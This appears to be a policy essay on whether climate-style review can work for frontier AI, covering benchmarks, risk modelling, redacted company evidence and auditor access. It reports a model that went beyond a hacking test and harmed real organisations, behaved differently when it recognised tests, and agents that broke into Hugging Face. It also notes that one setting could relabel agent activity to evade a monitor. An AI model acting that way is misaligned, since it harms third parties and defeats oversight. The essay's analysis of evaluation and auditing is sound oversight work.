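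The panel's last problem is agents, which make the tests themselves risky. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. This makes the tests safer but less like the conditions in which people use agents.

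The investigation afterwards showed how hard it is to interpret an agent's behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if a model appears to believe nothing is real.

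Newer models behaved badly less often in testing, but UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). A reviewer who recorded the lower rate as progress would be assuming that training was the cause.

The panel suggests remedies. Testers can replace fixed questions with changing environments in which a model has to act, although these cost more to build. They can examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but only if the company gives them access. They can monitor models after release, which avoids some problems of artificial tests, but developers have no common standard for analysing how people use their products without invading privacy.

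### What national institutes learned by testing together

Government institutes have run joint tests to find out how much a model's score depends on who tests it. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for its general knowledge, its ability in different languages and its tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

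A second exercise used more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. A model's safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI systems that graded the answers didn't always agree with human graders. In a third exercise, institutes from countries including Japan, Kenya and France tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking ability. They focused on how to run the tests, because methods for testing agents were too immature to compare models.

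The size of the effect varies from test to test, so no standard correction can remove it. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt scores 40% with one attempt and 92% if any success in five attempts counts. Real gains are usually smaller because a model tends to succeed or fail at a given task consistently. In METR's data, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would have happened in about 60% of cases if the attempts were independent.

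Both scores could be correct. A hospital that wants a dependable assistant should look at the score on the first attempt, but a reviewer worried about a criminal who keeps trying should allow many attempts. Governments settled a similar choice for methane by agreeing to count its warming over 100 years. The AI institutes could similarly agree on the number of attempts, but they would have to revisit the rest of the test set-up often because the software around an agent also improves.

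### Capability, risk and safety

Capability is what an AI system can do. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, so it also depends on who uses the system and how well others can defend themselves. Safety is harder to define, but here it means how far a system's behaviour and the protections around it keep risk low.

Suppose that criminals attempt 1,000 cyberattacks a year, that 2% succeed and that each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a new AI model doubles the success rate, the expected damage rises to $40 million. If defenders use the same model first to repair their systems, the success rate might instead fall to 1% and the expected damage to $10 million. The model's score on a hacking benchmark would be the same in both cases.

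A risk model is meant to fill this gap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which analysts map how a hazard could lead to harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each path is. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which divided a major accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates.

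That method works if engineers can list the possible failures in advance. General-purpose AI has too many uses for such a list, and a model's mistakes may not look like mistakes. As with evaluations, the European Union asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that means.

One leading proposal is to estimate the risk of particular scenarios, such as a type of cyberattack. Another is to use a Bayesian network, a map of how the probability of each event depends on others, which analysts can update when a new test result or incident comes in. Both depend partly on experts' estimates, and errors in those estimates multiply. If an analyst knew the number of attempted cyberattacks, their success rate and the cost of each successful one only to within a factor of three either way, the highest estimate of damage would be 729 times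 the lowest. An emissions inventory also multiplies uncertain figures, but for coal or oil it starts with fuel statistics that are usually reliable.

### Why safety has no agreed outcome indicator

An outcome indicator for AI safety would have to show that harm had become less likely. The absence of a disaster shows very little, because the disasters that most worry researchers would be rare. The UN AI Panel counted 107 notable models produced worldwide in 2025. If all were equally risky and none ever caused a catastrophe, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of one was below about 3% per model. Showing with the same confidence that the chance was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 models without a catastrophe.

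Smaller incidents happen more often, but the count depends on who reports them. Tests of model behaviour provide more data, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. People also disagree about what to count. Someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI would choose a different indicator from someone concerned about cyberattacks, and combining the two would require judging how much of one harm equals how much of the other.

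The harms from AI are hard to compare with one another, as are climate harms such as a flood in Bangladesh and a drought in Spain. But floods and droughts both become more dangerous as the world warms, so governments can use temperature as a shared indicator without first agreeing on how much each kind of damage matters. Nobody has found a single quantity that drives most AI harms.

### Climate measurement also took decades

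Defenders of an AI assessment can reply that climate science started with poor measurements too. Keeling began his CO2 record in 1958, but the IPCC did not publish its first guidelines for national emissions inventories until 1995. Scientists still give climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of CO2, as a range. An American panel under Jule Charney put it at 1.5–4.5°C in 1979. The IPCC gave the same likely range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5–4°C only in 2021, after governments had agreed three climate treaties.

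For capability, this reply is fairly convincing. ErnestScribbler's possible error, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, is larger than the uncertainty in Charney's range, but not vastly larger. If governments wanted a warning when AI reached a time horizon of one working month, an error of that size would make the warning a little over four months early or late at the current rate of progress. That is serious when AI changes this fast, but it doesn't make the measure useless.

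For safety, the comparison mostly fails. In 1958 scientists could disagree about what rising CO2 would do while agreeing on how much of it was in the air, but AI researchers have no agreed quantity to start from. Every value in Charney's range meant warming, so governments knew which direction policy should take. In the cyberattack example, the same improvement in capability could raise or lower the damage. Better instruments also reliably improved CO2 measurements, whereas a more capable AI model may be harder to measure than the one before it because it may change its behaviour when tested.

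Some of these measurement problems can be fixed. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model predicts success on new tasks better than METR's method did, and national institutes can agree on common test set-ups. Establishing the link from capability to harm requires a different kind of evidence, about how people use AI and what goes wrong when they do, and AI companies hold much of that evidence.

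## Can a review keep pace with AI and see inside the companies?

A climate reviewer can work with old figures because emissions change slowly. World emissions have grown by about 0.8% a year since 2015, so a total from six years ago would be about 5% too low today. AI capability changes far faster, and much of the evidence about it belongs to a few competing companies.

### What happens between two reports

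Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time, double about every 3.6 months. That gives a simple formula for how far they would grow between one report and the next:

**growth = 2^(months between reports ÷ 3.6)**

| Interval | Who works to it | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
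| 1 year | UN AI Panel | 10-fold (3.3 doublings) | 3-fold |
| 2 years | Countries reporting under the Paris Agreement | 100-fold (6.7 doublings) | 11-fold |
| 5 years | Global stocktake | 100,000-fold (16.7 doublings) | 380-fold |
| 6 years | IPCC, in a typical cycle | 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 1,200-fold |

The millionfold figure illustrates the mismatch between the two timetables and is not a forecast. The best public models can do tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. A task a million times longer would take one person about 14,000 working years, so nobody could time it. The trend also comes mostly from software tasks that a computer can score. Newsroom America cites MIT Technology Review's view that people often misread METR's original chart because its measures are complicated.

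The last column assumes a doubling time of seven months, the slow end of the "four to seven months" that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave in its July report. Even at that rate, a six-year cycle would miss ten doublings.

Delays within a review make the problem worse. A published review under the Paris Agreement may describe emissions from three years earlier. At the faster rate, a three-year-old finding about AI would also be ten doublings out of date.

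The UN panel's report was out of date within weeks. On 1 July 2026 the panel gave 88% as the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, using a chart whose data ended in the spring. By September the best score was 94%, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The share of problems that the best model got wrong had halved.

A panel could try to make up for a slow timetable by forecasting, as the IPCC does when it projects warming to 2100, but most recent forecasts of AI capability have been too cautious. Todd cites a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. The median answer was about 2054, but by Todd's account AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but still expected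 AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast that felt out of date within two months. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best AI time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. By early March a new model was already about halfway to 24, with a margin of error of 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecast has still held up better than Cotra feared. METR's November figure was 27 hours, well inside the range, though METR measured it on a new set of tasks.

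Forecasts about AI's effects have done better than forecasts about its benchmark scores. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP or employment by now. Governments care more about effects than scores, so a panel's forecasts may be more useful to them than forecasters' record on benchmarks suggests.

Pace is also less of a problem for a reviewer checking whether a developer kept a promise. If the developer released a model before finishing its biological-weapons test, that remains true however long the review takes. But a late finding is less useful, because by then people may have used the model for years and the company may have replaced it.

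Even a small, well-informed review takes time, and an early warning is much less useful if outsiders learn of it months later. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from using AI to automate its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and came out on 5 November, almost four months and about one doubling later. METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

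### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The UN panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". If a government waits for firm evidence of a danger and then takes 18 months to pass a law, time horizons could double five times, or grow 32-fold, before the law applies.

Laws can also take effect later than planned. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026.

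Some people conclude that governments should act before scientists agree. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, points out that climate diplomacy began that way. Governments held a UN conference on the environment in Stockholm in 1972 and agreed the climate convention in 1992. Perlo dates a very strong consensus on human responsibility for climate change to 2001. At the first annual climate summit, held in Berlin in 1995, German environment minister Angela Merkel acknowledged that countries disagreed but urged them not to "close their eyes". Countries adopted the Kyoto Protocol two years later.

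The climate history is good evidence that talks need not wait for consensus, but weaker evidence for setting strict limits on AI now. In 1995 negotiators disagreed about how much warming to expect, but they knew which gases to limit and could estimate each country's emissions. Governments setting an early limit on AI would have to choose what to measure, and a poor choice could restrict harmless models while missing dangerous ones.

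Climate diplomacy was slow even though it started early. Perlo notes that governments needed 21 annual summits to reach the Paris Agreement, whose emissions targets are not binding. Perlo's main lesson is that governments should outline agreements and draft text now, so that they have something ready if the risks become real.

The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Part of it is access, because evidence can exist inside a company for months before outsiders see any of it. If governments saw it sooner, they would have more time to act, even if AI developed just as fast.

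### The evidence that companies keep

IPCC authors can find most of what they need in journals and official reports, but much of the newest data on AI belongs to private companies. Pouget and colleagues add that AI researchers often publish important work without peer review because the field moves so fast.

The first version of the International AI Safety Report, in 2024, used only published sources and had no way to include confidential data. When a review asks companies for their data, legal worries and competition can influence what they choose to share.

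METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how far voluntary access can go. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models free of charge, mostly to analyse data. The evidence included details of how Anthropic trains its models, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

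METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. One published basis for the estimate was an index that combines many benchmark results. Anthropic's scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

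The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact non-public information, and it withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the cuts included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from speeding up further.

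METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, so another group of experts might have read it differently. Outsiders who doubt METR's conclusion can't see most of the key evidence behind it, whereas they can look up the studies and reviewers' comments behind an IPCC finding.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but had not doubled the pace. That statement was defensible, but it didn't show readers the doubt that the company expressed in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and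 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Redaction doesn't always do this much damage. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, it found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Companies can also allow critical reviews to be published. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so readers would have had to take the company's word for it if no reviewer had seen some of that evidence.

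### The argument over the redactions

In late November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White repeated that the missing information could accelerate other developers, accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and described this as a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

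Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that the company could still show it to a parliamentary committee. In Byrne's view, the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's reason for redacting material is a stronger argument against publishing it than against disclosing it confidentially. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing a method that speeds it up could increase the danger. The company also profits from keeping such methods secret, so an outsider can't tell whether it made a particular redaction for safety or commercial reasons. Showing the material to a few people who must keep it confidential would largely meet both concerns. The material could still leak, and MPs would need expert help to interpret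 it.

The climate system already makes this distinction, since expert reviewers can see information that a country marks as confidential but cannot publish it. Participants in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues suggested a similar split for AI, between what companies should tell the public and what they should tell institutions and evaluators.

### Access that a company can withdraw

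Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and companies can also refuse governments. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

The British government describes the relationship more warmly. In a written answer to an MP on 3 December, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office said its AI Security Institute has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. Both accounts can be true, since the answer does not claim that the institute tests every model, and the institute did test Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. But a reviewer who sees only some models can't tell whether the others were riskier.

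American arrangements are voluntary too. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order rules out any compulsory licence and does not mention testing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and it is unclear how their role will connect with that of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has separate testing agreements with five companies. The 30-day maximum is less than half the time METR spent at Anthropic answering one broad question.

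A company that can withdraw from a review has some influence over its reviewers, even if it never threatens to. Reviewers who publish a harsh finding may wonder whether the company will invite them back. This need not silence them. METR published a critical verdict in May, and Anthropic gave it much greater access three months later.

### A few companies in two countries

Nearly 200 countries emit greenhouse gases, whereas companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models. The supply chain for their hardware is also concentrated. The UN panel lists three steps where a single company has at least 80% of the world market: Nvidia designs the most advanced chips, ASML makes the machines that print them, and TSMC manufactures them.

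With so few parties, a review could be small. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time. At that rate, reviewing ten companies once a year would take roughly five full-time reviewers, or about 18 if the reviews were repeated every time the time horizon doubled. Covering more questions would take more people, but still a modest number for governments that already staff expert reviews of climate reports from around the world. METR alone has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

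But with few parties, a review loses more when one of them refuses to take part. If a small country stops reporting its emissions, the world total barely changes, and outsiders can estimate some of the missing figures from energy statistics. Reviewers might miss the most capable AI model in the world if a leading developer refuses a review, and they would have no comparable way to estimate what it can do.

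Information about how AI is developed is also more valuable to rivals than emissions data. A developer that learns how a competitor trains its models might catch up, whereas learning how much coal a neighbour burned doesn't show a country how to use coal better. The more a reviewer needs to know about how a company works, the more the company loses if the reviewer leaks it. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of parties, and having so few parties makes it worse because each company has only a handful of serious competitors to keep ahead of.

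Rewards for being first add to the pressure. An AI developer that delays a release to finish a safety test may lose customers to a competitor that didn't wait. Cutting emissions can be expensive, but no country gains a lasting advantage by emitting more than its rivals this year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", according to White, and has since proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. A common limit would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, but someone would have to check that developers complied, which would probably require the kind of evidence Anthropic withheld.

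Military rivalry also makes governments reluctant. Perlo accepts that the climate comparison breaks down here, because climate disputes have never involved the national security fears behind the AI race. But they have involved economic rivalry, which was damaging enough. The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions limits for China, and American politicians objected that their own industry would suffer while China burned cheap coal. An AI review that covered only one of the two countries would probably meet the same objection, with defence ministries adding to it.

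Military rivals have sometimes managed to check on each other despite secrecy. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Warheads stayed covered while inspectors counted them, so neither side had to reveal its designs. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Governments might be able to count AI chips in a similar way, but nobody can count a model's dangerous abilities from the outside.

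For now, the United States and China are building separate groups. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on chips, AI and rare minerals with 24 signatories. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants feared the two initiatives would deepen the divide. These participants doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models or how to report risks to the financial system. A company could probably help with either problem without revealing how it trains its models.

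## Which parts of climate review could work for AI?

Climate review relies on five tools: a common reporting format, outside expert review, stated levels of confidence, a collective stocktake, and questions from other governments. All five could work for AI with changes. The biggest change would be letting reviewers test models and see company records, because climate reviewers work from what a country submits.

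### A common reporting format

Countries can report emissions in a common format because they agree on what to count. AI developers could agree on a format for describing their tests long before anyone agrees on how to measure safety. For each model, a form could list who tested it, who paid for the testing, how long the testers had, what they had access to and what they may not publish.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside evaluators should work or disclose their results. Evaluators have begun to address this. According to Brundage and colleagues, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard, AEF-1, covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the test and any limits on access or publication.

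The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models around the time of its release. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Reporting at each release suits AI better than the Paris Agreement's two-year cycle.

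But the AI Office receives these reports in confidence. Companies need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce risk. The code also requires outside evaluation, although Brundage and colleagues note that this depends on companies finding qualified evaluators. In January 2026 they listed Meta and the Chinese developers among the companies that had not signed the code.

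### Outside expert review

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators much the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. METR tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting could relabel an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitoring. A reviewer who had only read a description of the system would probably have missed this.

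A second trial was more restricted. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

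An AI review would also struggle to find a team as international as those that check climate reports. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier models. All eight founders of the AI Evaluator Forum are based in the United States or Britain. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people from the global South are consistently underrepresented among evaluators. Countries that depend on imported models may not trust reviewers who all come from the countries that build them. The climate system already has a training programme and mixed teams, and both would help here.

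### Calibrated confidence

The IPCC rates the amount of evidence separately from how far the sources agree, and AI reviewers could use nearly the same method. If four teams each spend a week testing a model and find no sign that it could help build a biological weapon, agreement is high but evidence is limited. Reporting only "no sign of danger" would hide how limited the evidence is.

Probabilities are harder to give. Jackson and colleagues find that researchers who study catastrophic AI risks usually convey uncertainty only by describing several scenarios, without saying how likely each one is. The paper also describes a method in which analysts place each risk in a broad probability band and write down their assumptions, which is more honest than giving a precise figure that nobody can justify.

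AI findings also need an expiry condition. The IPCC's estimate of how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the world still applies after a country builds a new power station, but an AI model can change after it is audited. Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's conclusion to lapse when the company makes an important change to the model or its safeguards.

### A stocktake and questions from other governments

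An AI stocktake could count actions, such as how many models had been tested by outsiders, but it could not add up risk. The closest trial so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire on their models' abilities, how they use AI internally and how they monitor it. Charnock and colleagues note that the answers included information the companies had not published.

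AI would need a stocktake at least once a year, and unlike the Paris stocktake, it should name those that fall short. If it published only a collective total, each of the few leading AI developers could subtract its own figures and learn something about its rivals, but the public would learn nothing about any individual developer.

Questioning is the easiest part of climate review to copy, since it needs only a published report, a meeting and a deadline for answers. No international body yet does this for AI safety. Companies would have to attend alongside their governments, because governments often don't know the answers. A company may still answer in writing without handing over the material, as Liam Byrne found with Anthropic. The UN's Global Dialogue could host the sessions, but countries would first have to agree to report something to it.

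### One goal, three scores

Suppose governments and developers agree on the goal of having every frontier model tested before release by assessors its developer does not control. In the first year, developers release 12 frontier models and fill in a form for each. A small review team checks the forms with the assessors.

Outsiders tested nine of the 12 models. In three cases, they could use only the version that any customer gets, so the review team counts their access as inadequate. Two of the other six tests took place after release. The developer in one of those two cases had reported testing before release, but the assessor's records showed that the test began the day after release.

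| Requirement | Models that meet it | Share of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders tested the model | 9 | 75% |
| They also had adequate access | 6 | 50% |
| They also tested it before release | 4 | 33% |

All three percentages are accurate, and a press officer could truthfully quote 75%. But the score should be 33%, because the goal requires a test before release and a test without adequate access hardly counts. If the team had not checked the test dates, the score would have been 42%.

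The score also depends on which models count. If developers persuade the team that the three untested models were minor updates, the score rises to four out of nine, or 44%, without any more testing. If the team adds three untested models that companies use only internally, it falls to four out of 15, or 27%. Governments therefore need to settle the definitions before the first forms arrive. If they change the definitions later, they should recalculate the scores for earlier years, as countries do with emissions.

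The team would report the reasons for failure along with the score. Of the eight models that fell short, three had no outside test, three had tests with too little access, and two were tested too late. At the questioning session, other governments could ask about each case. Fixing a late test might take only a different release schedule, whereas fixing poor access would require a new agreement with the assessors. The result would be published in the stocktake and compared with later years, though with only 12 models, a single release could raise the score by eight percentage points.

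### Why 100% would not mean safe

If all 12 models met the goal the following year, the score would be 100%. But the score is only a process indicator, so a developer could learn that its model gives dangerous advice about pathogens, release it anyway and still meet the goal.

Tests also miss dangerous abilities. If three of the 12 models had such an ability and each test had an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance of catching all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The chance of missing at least one would be about 49%, before allowing for models that recognise a test and behave differently. Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 statement by the British AI Security Institute that evaluations cannot certify a system as "safe".

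Checking models at release is also too late for some risks. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so a check just before public release would not have prevented the break-in. This is one reason Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine how developers use AI inside the company.

Reviewers could get closer to an outcome indicator by measuring the share of discovered problems that developers fix. If assessors found ten serious problems and confirmed by retesting that developers had fixed seven before release, the 70% repair rate would be better evidence of protection than the share of models tested. But this measure could also reward assessors for searching less thoroughly, since developers can more easily fix a short list of problems.

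Another option is to make the test more closely resemble the harm in question. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which can answer biology questions can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of what non-experts could achieve with the model. Such a trial still wouldn't measure how likely anyone is to try to make a weapon.

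### How much access is enough?

An assessor with black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also reveals some of the calculations inside the model, while white-box access opens the whole model and lets the assessor retrain it. The EU's code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't say which kind. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while grey-box access may suit a large gain in capability and white-box access a step change. Such a rule would give developers a reason to describe a new model as a minor update.

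The quality of an assessment also depends on when assessors get access to a model and for how long. In 2025, Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the British institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 working days. Assessors who have to wait until release usually test a version with commercial safeguards, which can hide what the model could do without them.

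The value of seeing inside a model depends on what the auditor is checking. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's access, number of queries and computing resources. Extra queries and computing helped more than extra access when auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive when auditors had to detect a developer passing off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. When auditors tried to detect lies by four language models, access to a single internal layer gave them most of the benefit of inside access.

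The first two experiments used small models that the researchers had trained, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to frontier models. But the results suggest that no single definition of "adequate" suits every test. Negotiators can also use the results to bargain, because a company that refuses to open its model could sometimes offer more queries instead.

Miles Brundage and colleagues set out four assurance levels that combine access, time and scrutiny of the whole company. Brundage now works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes AI audits.

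| Level | What auditors do | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test one system for weeks or a few months, with some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that are hard to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Spend months repeating company tests, checking records and interviewing staff | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
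| 3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Add tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level 1 and recommended level 2 as the next goal for leading developers. Auditing all 12 models in the example at level 1 would cost roughly $4–7 million. The researchers considered level 4 infeasible for now but thought the United States and China might eventually need it to verify an agreement with each other.

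### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An assessor with excellent access may still depend on the developer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence by who engages and pays the auditor. Self-review ranks lowest, then review by another team in the same organisation, then review by a separate firm that the developer pays. An auditor engaged by a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, ranks higher still.

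Under the White House Accord, developers hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore audit controls it had helped design. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter auditor qualifications.

An experiment in India suggests that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a trial with 473 factories. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard,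 and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

AI auditors could also be paid from a central fund, by insurers or through a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues discuss all three but don't choose between them, because there is little evidence about which works best. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms and is funded by them. Such a body could stop a developer from choosing a lenient assessor, but the industry as a whole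 might still influence it.

Charities and governments have conflicts too. AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage sees the donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability, but a sceptic could see a conflict of interest. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about AI catastrophe. Government assessors face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had asked officials at the US Commerce Department's AI safety centre to report to it informally. A review team could reduce these problems by using assessors with different funders and publishing the assessors'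 interests.

### Confidential findings and public summaries

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. If one of the four assessors who met the goal in the example had needed the developer's permission to publish, a strict reading of "does not control" would lower the score from 33% to 25%.

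Brundage and colleagues would send the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. Charnock and colleagues, in their proposal for embedded assessments, recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not unfavorable findings, and the evaluator would say whether the cuts affected the conclusions.

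The two proposals work best together, because a regulator with the full report could judge the evidence that the public can't see.

### What could follow a failed review?

Publicity is the mildest consequence, and it works only if the review names the developer. A company might refuse an assessment rather than publish a bad result. To discourage this, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as is already accepted practice in financial auditing.

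Governments could also refuse to buy unaudited models, especially for hospitals and defence. This would put little pressure on developers that don't sell to governments, and none on companies that haven't released a product. Insurers could reach more of the market by charging unaudited companies higher premiums, but some have instead started to exclude AI-related harm from their policies.

Access to a large market is a stronger incentive. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or order it off the European market, and fine the company. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Such laws can apply to a foreign company that wants local customers, although a government may hesitate to block a model that its own businesses depend on.

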